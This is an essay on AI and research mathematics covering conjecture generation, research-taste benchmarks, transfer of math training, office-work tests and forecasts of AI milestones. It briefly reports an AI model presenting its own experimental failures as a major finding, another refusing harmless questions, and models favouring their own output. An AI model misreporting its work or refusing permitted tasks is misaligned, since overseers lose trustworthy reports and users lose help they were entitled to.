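Programs have been proposing conjectures for half a century. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) started with simple concepts about sets, followed hundreds of rules about what was interesting, and rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. Simon Colton's program HR produced the concept of a number divisible by its number of divisors, such as 12, which has six. HR also produced the conjecture that every odd number of this kind is a square. The proof is short. An odd number has only odd divisors, so if the number of divisors is one of them, it must be odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors.

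Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, was more useful to mathematicians. It kept a collection of graphs, or networks, and proposed inequalities between their properties. It discarded any inequality that failed for one of its graphs, and later versions also required each new conjecture to improve on all earlier ones for at least one graph. One of its conjectures was that in any connected network of acquaintances, the average distance between two people is at most the size of the largest group of mutual strangers. In a chain of four people who each know only their neighbours, the average distance is 10/6, or about 1.7, and the largest such group has two people. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

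Graffiti did this without a sense of beauty, but Fajtlowicz had chosen the field, the properties and the rule for discarding conjectures. Language models are more flexible. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that develop a conjecture together with a partial argument for or against it, while other agents reject restatements and trivial variations. *Moonshine* (2026) describes an agent that started from the Jacobian conjecture and formulated a version for a class of neural networks. A month later, Alpöge and Claude showed that the original conjecture was false in three or more dimensions.

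It is hard to tell whether such conjectures are good. Abouzaid and colleagues compare mathematics to conceptual art, in which the idea comes first and the execution second, but for First Proof they had no concrete way to test whether AI can produce the idea. Bryan Birch, who helped formulate a famous conjecture from computer calculations in the 1960s, has proposed a kind of Turing test for mathematical discoveries by machines. According to *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), the test requires a discovery to uncover a concrete mathematical structure and to be important enough to spark new research. Both criteria are sensible, but nobody can apply the second until years after the discovery.

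A quicker method is to ask experts for their first impressions. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 agents 30 published papers and asked each agent for one new conjecture per paper. One agent could use any method. Another had to record how the theorems in related papers built on one another, for instance by weakening an assumption. For a paper about a variant of the game Nim, the first agent proposed a conjecture about the same game, and the second proposed one about a family of games.

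In 90 comparisons, three language models preferred the second agent's conjecture 50 times and the first agent's 29 times, with 11 ties. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers preferred the second agent's conjecture for eight of them, without knowing which agent had produced each conjecture. Random choices would favor the second agent at least that often about 19% of the time. The mathematician agreed with the majority of the models on nine of the 12 papers, and at least that much agreement would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

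The models rated the second agent's conjectures as more significant and ambitious but less plausible. This makes the preference hard to interpret, because claiming more than is true can make almost any conjecture look more significant. Conway and Norton's conjecture was both ambitious and correct, but a reader can judge only the ambition from a first impression.

### Predicting what people find interesting

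In Mishra, Machino and colleagues' *A Matter of Interest* (2025), 63 people recruited online and 12 language models rated school contest problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Each model's average interest ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in the people's averages. Ratings from one half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted the average about as well as other people did.

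The models' ratings of interest seemed to follow a different pattern, though. Difficulty explained 47% of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings but at least 90% for the reasoning models, which rated hard problems as interesting and easy ones as dull. The models' ratings also varied much less than people's did. Mistral 7B, which is far weaker at mathematics than GPT-5, came closest to matching the spread of human ratings. The researchers also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 IMO about what makes a problem interesting, and most of the models did not reproduce the variety of their answers either. The work did not involve research mathematicians.

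Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, instead used choices that mathematicians had already made. Contributors to Lean's Mathlib library highlight the main results by listing them at the top of each file, and 3,205 theorems are highlighted this way. Gangloff trained a simple statistical model to predict which theorems were highlighted, using features such as the lengths of the statement and proof. The table shows how often each method ranked a highlighted item above an unhighlighted one. Guessing would score 50%.

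| Method | Main theorems | Main definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Features visible when somebody writes the item | 78% | 61% |
| How much later work uses the item | 58% | 68% |
| A language model's rating | 76% | 55% |

A theorem's importance is fairly predictable as soon as somebody proves it, and adding information about later use did not improve the prediction. Main theorems tended to have proofs that were long relative to their statements and drew on several fields. The importance of a definition is much harder to predict, and later use is the best guide to it. By this standard, it is too early to judge the "right definition" that Alpöge credits for his December results.

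Memory does not seem to explain the language model's success. On another task, picking out the theorems that authors mention in their introductions, it did slightly better on papers from after its release than on older ones. The model was Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

The main weakness of this test is that much of the choosing has already been done, since every theorem in Mathlib is there because somebody thought it worth proving and formalizing. To get closer to the choices a researcher makes, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 important theorems, for example by adding an unnecessary restriction. Without clues from the surrounding text, the statistical model picked the original theorem 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. Even this small advantage largely disappeared on types of variant it had not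 trained on. A system could also maximise Gangloff's score by writing needlessly long proofs, which AlphaProof sometimes did without any such incentive.

### Research judgement outside mathematics

If AI systems have good research judgement in general, it should also show in fields where no program can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one proposal and the scores differed by at least two points.

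The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. If ten models guessed independently, the chance that at least one reached 60% would be about one in three, so even the best score may be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both got full marks on the 2026 IMO problems, scored close to 50%.

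Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. The test's 92 pairs are too few to show which of the models has better judgement, but none came close to the near-perfect scores that leading models reach on olympiad problems.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Before the discussions, estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%, and some disagreements came from misreading a proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models may also have had a correctable bias. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it. On 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

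Another way to avoid relying on opinions is to check predictions against what happened later. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict how quickly papers will gather citations, and finds that leading models are "quite bad" at it. But *TastyBench* also cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of taste, since a paper can attract them by being useful, fashionable or wrong.

### Who chose the problems of 2026

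People posed all the famous questions that AI systems answered in 2026, and nearly always also decided which one a system should work on.

| Question | Who posed it | Who chose it for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Erdős, 1946 | OpenAI, in a test on Erdős problems |
| Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | Alpöge, prompted by Akhil Mathew |
| Share of the zeta function's zeros on the critical line | Number theorists, since the 1940s | Claude, after giving up on the Riemann hypothesis |
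| Navier–Stokes | The Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | OpenAI, after hearing rumours of a solution |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge |

The third row comes closest to an exception. Claude chose for itself which question to try instead, which took some judgement about dead ends and promising alternatives. But number theorists had been competing to improve the percentage for decades, so Claude did not have to work out that it was important.

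Even when prompts were very casual, a person had chosen the problem. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* reports that in July, a start-up founder named Dmitry Rybin asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" and kept prodding it until it succeeded. Rybin had already picked the hypothesis about network flows that he wanted it to disprove.

AI systems have sometimes supplied the conjecture themselves. According to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), GPT-5.2 conjectured a new formula for interactions between gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. This resembles one step of Conway and Norton's work, although the physicists working with the model had already chosen the subject.

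New concepts have mostly come from people, after an AI has produced a result. One of OpenAI's August results was an infinite group that no finite structure can approximate. It closed a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly wrote another paper simplifying the result and building on it. Thom told the Post that the AI had solved the problem very cleverly, but that the new concepts emerged when people engaged with its proof.

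### Whether taste can be learned from the record

Some people regard taste as a separate ability from skill at proofs. Gangloff thinks that models have not yet mastered producing new and meaningful premises, and that their 2026 results all came from working toward fixed goals within an existing framework. The TASTE scores also fit this view, because models with perfect olympiad scores were barely distinguishable from chance. In people, the two abilities probably develop together, since mathematicians who spend years solving problems also learn which ones were worth the effort. A model can do millions of exercises without getting any information about what the answers led to.

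On the other view, taste is a prediction about what will prove useful, and models can learn it from the record as students do. Litt came close to this view when he suggested to Epoch AI that the philosophies and analogies mathematicians develop, which can seem mystical, may just be a way of compressing many ideas a person has absorbed. Gangloff's results offer some support for this view too. One set of preferences accounted for 91% to 99% of what could be predicted about three different ways of singling out theorems in Mathlib. A model trained on Mathlib's lists of notable theorems as of one date typically ranked the theorems people later added to them above nearly 90% of the other candidates.

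That is much better evidence for theorems than for definitions. A fairer test of the second view would be to train a model only on mathematics published before 2010, ask it which new definitions from 2010 people would use most, and compare its answers with what happened. If it did well, we would have little reason to think of taste as a separate faculty.

A result's importance also depends partly on facts outside mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that a theorem becomes important partly because people have failed to prove it for decades, and that much mathematics exists because scientists needed it. A model can learn these facts from what people write, but it couldn't work them out by exploring mathematics alone.

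Another drawback of learning from the record is that it contains what people pursued and very little about what they passed over. A model that had learned mathematicians' taste perfectly in 2025 would have shared their belief that the unit distance conjecture was true, and might not have looked for a counterexample. AI systems have benefited from being able to make attempts that an expert with good taste would have considered a waste of time. A bad choice of problem matters much less when an attempt takes a few hours of computation than when it takes years of somebody's career.

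### The Library of Babel

When attempting a problem takes little effort, choosing what to read matters more. Litt's thought experiment about this is named after Jorge Luis Borges's story *The Library of Babel*, in which a library contains every possible 410-page book. Each book has 1,312,000 characters from an alphabet of 25, so the number of books has more than 1.8 million digits. If a theorem has a clear proof that fits in one book, the library contains that proof. The library would still not help a mathematician, because almost every book is gibberish and many of the rest contain convincing mistakes.

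Suppose Lean removed every book with an error. The remaining books would include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but also a proof that 1,000,001 + 1 = 1,000,002 and endless others like it. Lean cannot rank them by importance. On this argument, producing correct proofs is only part of mathematics, because somebody still has to find the proofs that matter and understand them.

The comparison with Borges's library is less convincing for an AI system that answers the questions people ask it. The library has no catalogue, so readers have to search for the books worth reading, but a mathematician who can ask a good question and get back a proof doesn't have to search. Such a system could be immensely useful without any taste of its own. But it would not have the mathematical ability of a good researcher, and it would also depend on people to choose the questions in any other field where that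 is most of the work.

AI systems also produce results that nobody asked for. A mathematician who spent one working day on each of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release would need nearly three years to read them all. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told the Post that mathematics might become like curating a museum, with people choosing from what AI discovers. Litt described a worse possibility at the same meeting, in a talk called "The End of Mathematics". AI could produce so much advanced research that there would be little reason to keep training human experts, and there might eventually be nobody with the expertise to choose among the results.

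## Does mathematical ability carry over to other work?

One way to test whether mathematical ability carries over is to train a language model only on mathematics problems for a while, then test it on other tasks. If it gets better at writing programs or answering medical questions, some of what it learned applies outside mathematics. Its olympiad score is a poor guide to its other abilities if it improves only at mathematics.

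### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran this experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small open-weight model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They trained copies of the model in different ways on the same set of mathematics problems with known answers. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers. Another learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions to those problems. The table shows scores in percent.

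| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
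| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy that learned by reinforcement learning improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, while the copy that learned by imitation got worse on six of them. Their mathematics scores were only four points apart, so nobody could have predicted from those scores alone how differently the two would do on the other tests. Huan and colleagues found much the same pattern among more than 20 existing open-weight models, where the training method predicted transfer better than size or design did.

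To measure transfer, they divide one average gain by another:

transferability = (average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

The model trained by reinforcement learning has a reported index of 79.6 on the four other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and medicine) and 29.3 on the remaining four tests. The planning test greatly inflates the first figure, because its score rose from a very low 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of more than 500%. Without planning, the index falls to about 15. The other three reasoning tests improved by an average of 9.5 percentage points, a real but modest gain compared with the 26 points in mathematics.

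Some of the changes may also have little to do with reasoning. In HaluEval, a model has to say whether an answer contains invented facts, so guessing would score about 50%. The imitating copy scored 2.3%, probably because it failed to reply in a form that the marking program could read, not because it misjudged nearly every answer. The original model also scored below 50%, so part of what it learned from reinforcement learning may have been how to answer a question at all.

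Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning transfers better because it strengthens solutions the model already produces, and so changes the model less than imitation, which pushes it towards another model's way of writing. Their measurements of the models' internal activity partly support this. On the mathematics tests, imitation shifted the activity more than twice as far as reinforcement learning did. But on the four tests that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 38.2 and 36.9, even though the copy trained by imitation lost 25 points on average and the copy trained by reinforcement learning gained nearly eight, so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation.

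The experiment is moderately good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve a model's related reasoning. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far larger and have already trained on many kinds of task, so they may have less left to gain from mathematics. A useful comparison would be how much the same model gains from reinforcement learning on something else, such as crosswords. If the gains were similar, the benefit would come from practice at answering questions rather than from mathematics in particular.

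### Scores that rise together

Outsiders can't train a leading company's model on mathematics alone to see whether it improves at other work, so most people compare the scores of different models instead. Models that do well at mathematics usually do well at other things too, but this doesn't show that mathematical skill helps with those things. A company with more computing power, more data and better researchers will tend to produce a model that is better at everything, even if no skill helps any other. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because both foot size and vocabulary increase with age.

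*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Some involve arithmetic, sorting a list or editing a string of letters. Others use images, such as one that asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

Across the 18 models, scores on mathematical and symbolic questions correlate at about 0.87 with scores on visual questions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A model that scores one point higher on the mathematical and symbolic questions scores, on average, about 1.1 points higher on the visual ones. If improving a model's mathematics improved its vision at that rate, a gain of 42 points in mathematics should add roughly 47 points in vision.

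Kelly and colleagues also ran the same models with different amounts of reasoning. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its score on the mathematical questions rose by 42.4 points, from 55.1% to 97.5%, while its score on the visual questions rose by only 3.1 points. This does not rule out transfer, because extra thinking time isn't the same as extra training. But it does show that a high correlation between models is weak evidence about what happens when one model gets better at mathematics.

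If mathematical skill carries over to anything, it should carry over to programming, which also requires long chains of exact reasoning. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with separate versions for different fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. But Fable 5.1's overall score was 164 in Lee's comparison and 166 in a later one by Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so a difference of two or three points should not carry much weight.

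But the same split appears in another test, GDPx, which has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. The fields are also still very hard for every model. The best model scored 12% when *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the test at the start of November.

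### Getting easy questions right every time

Kelly and colleagues were mainly interested in consistency. They arranged their questions in 136 families of four, in which the wording or the picture changes but the task doesn't. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model is correct on all 16 attempts when it tries each question in a family four times.

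Under this harsh standard, one wrong answer in six attempts lowers a family's score by two-thirds, because four attempts drawn from those six have only a one-in-three chance of all being correct. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
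| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

People who answered one of these questions from each family, without calculators or other tools, got 90.8% right, after Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions people found hardest. Every model in the table did at least slightly better on a single try, so the models' errors do not mean that they could do research mathematics but not simple tasks.

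Nobody tested whether people could get all 16 right. If their mistakes were independent, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 right about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes certainly did. If they had been independent, its strict score would have been only about 70%.

The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Opus 5.5 lost more than four points because it refused to answer some harmless questions, which has nothing to do with reasoning.

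The pattern of mistakes is better evidence about generality than the total. Before the hardest questions were removed, people were most accurate on the visual ones, at 84%, and least accurate on the mathematical ones, at 76%. The models were the other way round, with 83% on the visual questions and 98% on the mathematical ones. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and many were near misses, such as a count off by one. In these models, strong mathematical ability doesn't imply basic visual ability, though people naturally expect it to because someone who can prove a hard theorem can nearly always count the mugs in a picture.

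Some of the other errors suggest that the models rely on familiar patterns. In 8% of wrong answers, they either solved the well-known version of a puzzle even though a detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. Contest problems are designed to be new, but few are near-copies of a famous problem with a different answer, so an olympiad would seldom expose this weakness.

### The work of a research group

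An olympiad problem and an easy question about coffee mugs have answers that people can check quickly, but much professional work doesn't. Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project, designing a graphic and drafting a short article, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October test of six models on 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but the work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. Models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that depended on judgement.

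One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to research. While running a small experiment on other language models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. A mathematician who made a comparable mistake in Lean would get an error message, but nothing in the experiment flagged GPT-6 Astra's mistake.

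The November round tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is consistent with their near-chance scores at choosing between research proposals in TASTE.

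The models may be closer to the standard than a total of zero completed tasks suggests. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only 14% of the time, and would need about 93% on each to have an even chance. A model could therefore improve a great deal before completing any task. Epoch AI had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the total low even as they improve.

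The results for the two Astra models count against treating one score as a measure of general ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, but both averaged 65% on Epoch AI's office work. If the two rounds were equally strict, the gain in reliability on easy questions didn't improve performance on the office work. Fable 5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the easy questions and 17 points ahead on the office work, so the two tests rank these models in opposite orders.

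More results are available for GPT-6 Astra than for most models. The percentages below measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, but they give an idea of the range. OpenAI reported the results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
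| Hard mathematics with a definite answer (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 98% |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | 99.9% |
| Proofs of unpublished results (First Proof, third batch) | 7 of 10 |
| Easy questions, one try | 96.8% |
| Easy questions, all 16 tries | 83.4% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI's own work | 65% of requirements, no task acceptable as submitted |

The result on ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence here that the model can do more than mathematics and programming, because the games are new to the player. The model also scored higher on OSWorld 2.0 than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%, and it needed about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. But an ARC-AGI-3 game has a clear goal, even if the player must discover it, so it is more like a contest problem than like planning a research project.

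Even a very high score on a test of professional tasks would leave some of the job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such benchmarks and expected progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. But they concluded that the tasks were too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs. Somebody had already decided what needed doing and collected the necessary material, much as a contest committee does for contestants.

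### Two readings of the Riemann proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who won the olympiad bet, regards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign that had been identified in advance. Kai Williams suggested in Understanding AI in November that this kind of ability may not extend beyond mathematics and coding.

Both readings predict that AI systems will prove famous theorems, so such a proof wouldn't show which is right. Naming a sign in advance prevents people from changing the standard later, but it doesn't make the sign better at distinguishing the two readings.

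If AI models' success in mathematics is a sign of general ability, they should soon become as impressive in fields where problems are vague and results are hard to judge. If the ability is limited to mathematics and coding, they should keep improving at mathematics but lag well behind in most other expert work.

| Prediction | General ability | Stays within mathematics and coding | Evidence so far |
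|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of training on mathematics | Gains in most fields | Gains mainly in code | Modest gains in science and code, hardly any in medicine or following instructions, in one small model |
| Models' skill at unfamiliar games | High | Low | High |
| Models' skill at open-ended professional work | Soon high | Stays low | Below the standard for employees in November 2026 |
| The gap between mathematics and other work | Closes | Persists or widens | Unknown |

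The narrow reading, taken literally, already conflicts with some evidence. Besides the result on ARC-AGI-3, Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Playing that game is neither mathematics nor programming. A more plausible version would distinguish proofs and games, which machines can check or score, from most other work, which they can't reliably check.

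Epoch AI's results fit this version fairly well, though they do not refute Yudkowsky. A warning sign comes before what it warns of, so he can accept that current models fail at office work and still expect them to succeed soon. The best score in Epoch AI's tests rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, fast enough that predicting lasting failure looks risky. But a reading that allows for any delay can't be proven wrong. It would be easier to test if Yudkowsky gave a date by which models should meet a standard like Epoch AI's.

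Epoch AI also tested models that anyone could use, and Anthropic may have given Alpöge a better one. If so, the model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis might have done better at Epoch AI's tasks. Giving that model the same 11 tasks would be an easy way to find out.

AI systems could also become good at most kinds of work without any transfer from mathematics. Companies can collect examples and marking schemes for law, accounting or graphic design, and train a model on each. An employer would hardly care whether a model became good at accounting by practising accounting or proofs. But a model that needs separate training for every field will fail in a new one, and outsiders rarely know enough about a company's training to tell which fields are new to its model.

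## Milestones proposed for research mathematics by AI

People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, so Yudkowsky did not invent that standard after the proof appeared. Mathematicians, forecasters and traders have proposed other milestones too, some with exact terms and money at stake. Without terms set in advance, believers and sceptics can each decide after a success whether it was the decisive test.

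### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

In March 2025, Daniel Litt posted a thread on X mocking inflated predictions about AI. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, replied by offering to bet $250 that by 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in the field. Litt agreed to pay $750 if it could, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

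The full terms of the bet are in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, a market Besiroglu (2025) opened on the prediction site Manifold. By March 2030, an AI must be able to do new research without detailed mathematical guidance, at the level of papers the *Annals* published in 2025. It may use up to $100,000 of computation per paper, a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write one. Litt, the judge, understood the bet to be about a repeatable ability, so a single good paper would not be enough, but he said an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably settle it. If the outcome was unclear, he intended to favour Besiroglu.

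At these odds, Besiroglu would break even if he had a 25% chance of winning. He thought AI would most likely reach the standard just after 2030, which suggests a probability a little under one half. At 45%, his expected profit was

0.45 × $750 − 0.55 × $250 = $200

Litt thought models would probably be doing high-quality research within a couple of decades, so he had reason to think the chance by 2030 was well below 25%.

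In February 2026, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. Marginal Revolution quotes his statement, in which he admits that he misjudged both existing and future models. He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI published its ten results from Astra, although he thought no AI had yet written a number theory paper of the required quality. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes his reason: "it's clear I was wrong about what capabilities were necessary to produce one".

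Litt had imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He told Be Giant that this was "definitely not true", and that the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He said the models still lacked many of the skills that people use in research, but were so far ahead of people in other ways that they could often do without those skills.

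One trader on the Manifold market had argued that a win for Besiroglu would mean AI progress was by then self-reinforcing. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each, AI could match its annual output for $4 million and produce a hundred times as much for $400 million. A company could spend similar sums on having AI improve AI. That argument assumes that a model that can write some *Annals* papers can write papers of every kind. Litt conceded for nearly the opposite reason, so his concession is poor evidence for the trader's conclusion.

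It is still unclear whether any AI has met the original terms. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof from October is an obvious candidate, but the company has not disclosed how much the proof cost or how much people helped. Alpöge chose the approach for the full Riemann proof, so that proof was not autonomous. Another trader had warned that a company with billions of dollars at stake could claim success while people guided the model in the background.

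### A Millennium Prize problem

Forecasters have used several definitions of what counts as solving a Millennium Prize problem, and the proofs of 2026 satisfy some of them better than others.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly asks several hundred experts for forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August 2025, it asked when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises it. The institute does so only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced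 it without AI.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) counts a solution only if the AI was "operating independently" and a paper on the solution appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* allows people to design and train the model but not to contribute any new mathematical insight.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof from September has the best claim to autonomy. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. However, they passed key ideas from one team of agents to another, and a strict judge might count choosing which ideas to pass on as an insight. The proof also relies on an external force, and Scientific American judged that it solves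 the Clay problem as written but not the version many experts have in mind.

Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof removed that objection, but two experts had worked on it. That proof and the Riemann proof would therefore probably fail the Manifold rule, although both could count as substantial assistance under LEAP's rule. Clay had not awarded a prize for any of them by early December, and OpenAI said it would not seek one.

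A broader market avoids some of these difficulties. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* covers the conjectures that Wikipedia listed as open on 1 August 2025, and requires most mathematicians to accept the AI's proof. In April 2026, traders gave this a 29% chance before 2027. Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on the list, appeared three months later.

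### What forecasters expected

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | December 2024 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium problem in about 2054 | 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | Google DeepMind is a year to 18 months from solving a Millennium problem | OpenAI announced a solution after about 20 months |
| LEAP experts, median | August–September 2025 | AI helps solve a Millennium problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Proofs in 2026, not yet recognised by Clay |
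| Benjamin Todd | August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Metaculus, on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by anyone | July 2026 | The 2040s | November 2026 |

The first forecast, from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers, missed by 28 years, which is hard to excuse. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) includes the survey in a review of 18 months of predictions. The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis had moved to 2035 by the week before the proof. Mowshowitz notes that such figures lag behind what people believe because many forecasters do not update their entries. He also quotes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

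LEAP's forecast was better than it looks, because Clay waits two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), told FRI that he gave only 2% for 2027 because somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. For 2030 he gave 40%, about twice the panel's median, largely because he took Hassabis's statement seriously. Because of the wait, the answer for 2027 will be no even if every mathematician accepts the proofs of 2026, so the experts' 10% is weak evidence of what they thought AI could do. Their 20% for 2030 is better evidence, but some of them may have been thinking of the wait there too. Clay has awarded only one prize, more than seven years after the solution was published.

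Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and its performance on problems that need new insight. In this case, the benchmark was a better guide to research ability than he had expected.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. That result already exceeded Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026.

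Todd thinks part of his mistake was expecting scores to rise by equal numbers of percentage points. A better method is to assume that the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor each year. In Epoch AI's comparison, the score rose from 2% to 40.7%, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Another such year would give 96% by the end of 2026, very close to what happened. But OpenAI's model o3 had reached 24% soon after the first score, and starting from there gives a forecast of only 60%. An accurate forecast therefore depended on choosing the right starting point, which is much easier in hindsight.

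### Milestones without terms

In his February statement, Litt also asked whether a model can come up with a new technique, make an interesting new definition or ask the right question. He saw no reason why any part of research should be permanently beyond models. He admitted that he himself might not meet the standard of inventing something as important as the scheme, a basic concept of modern algebraic geometry.

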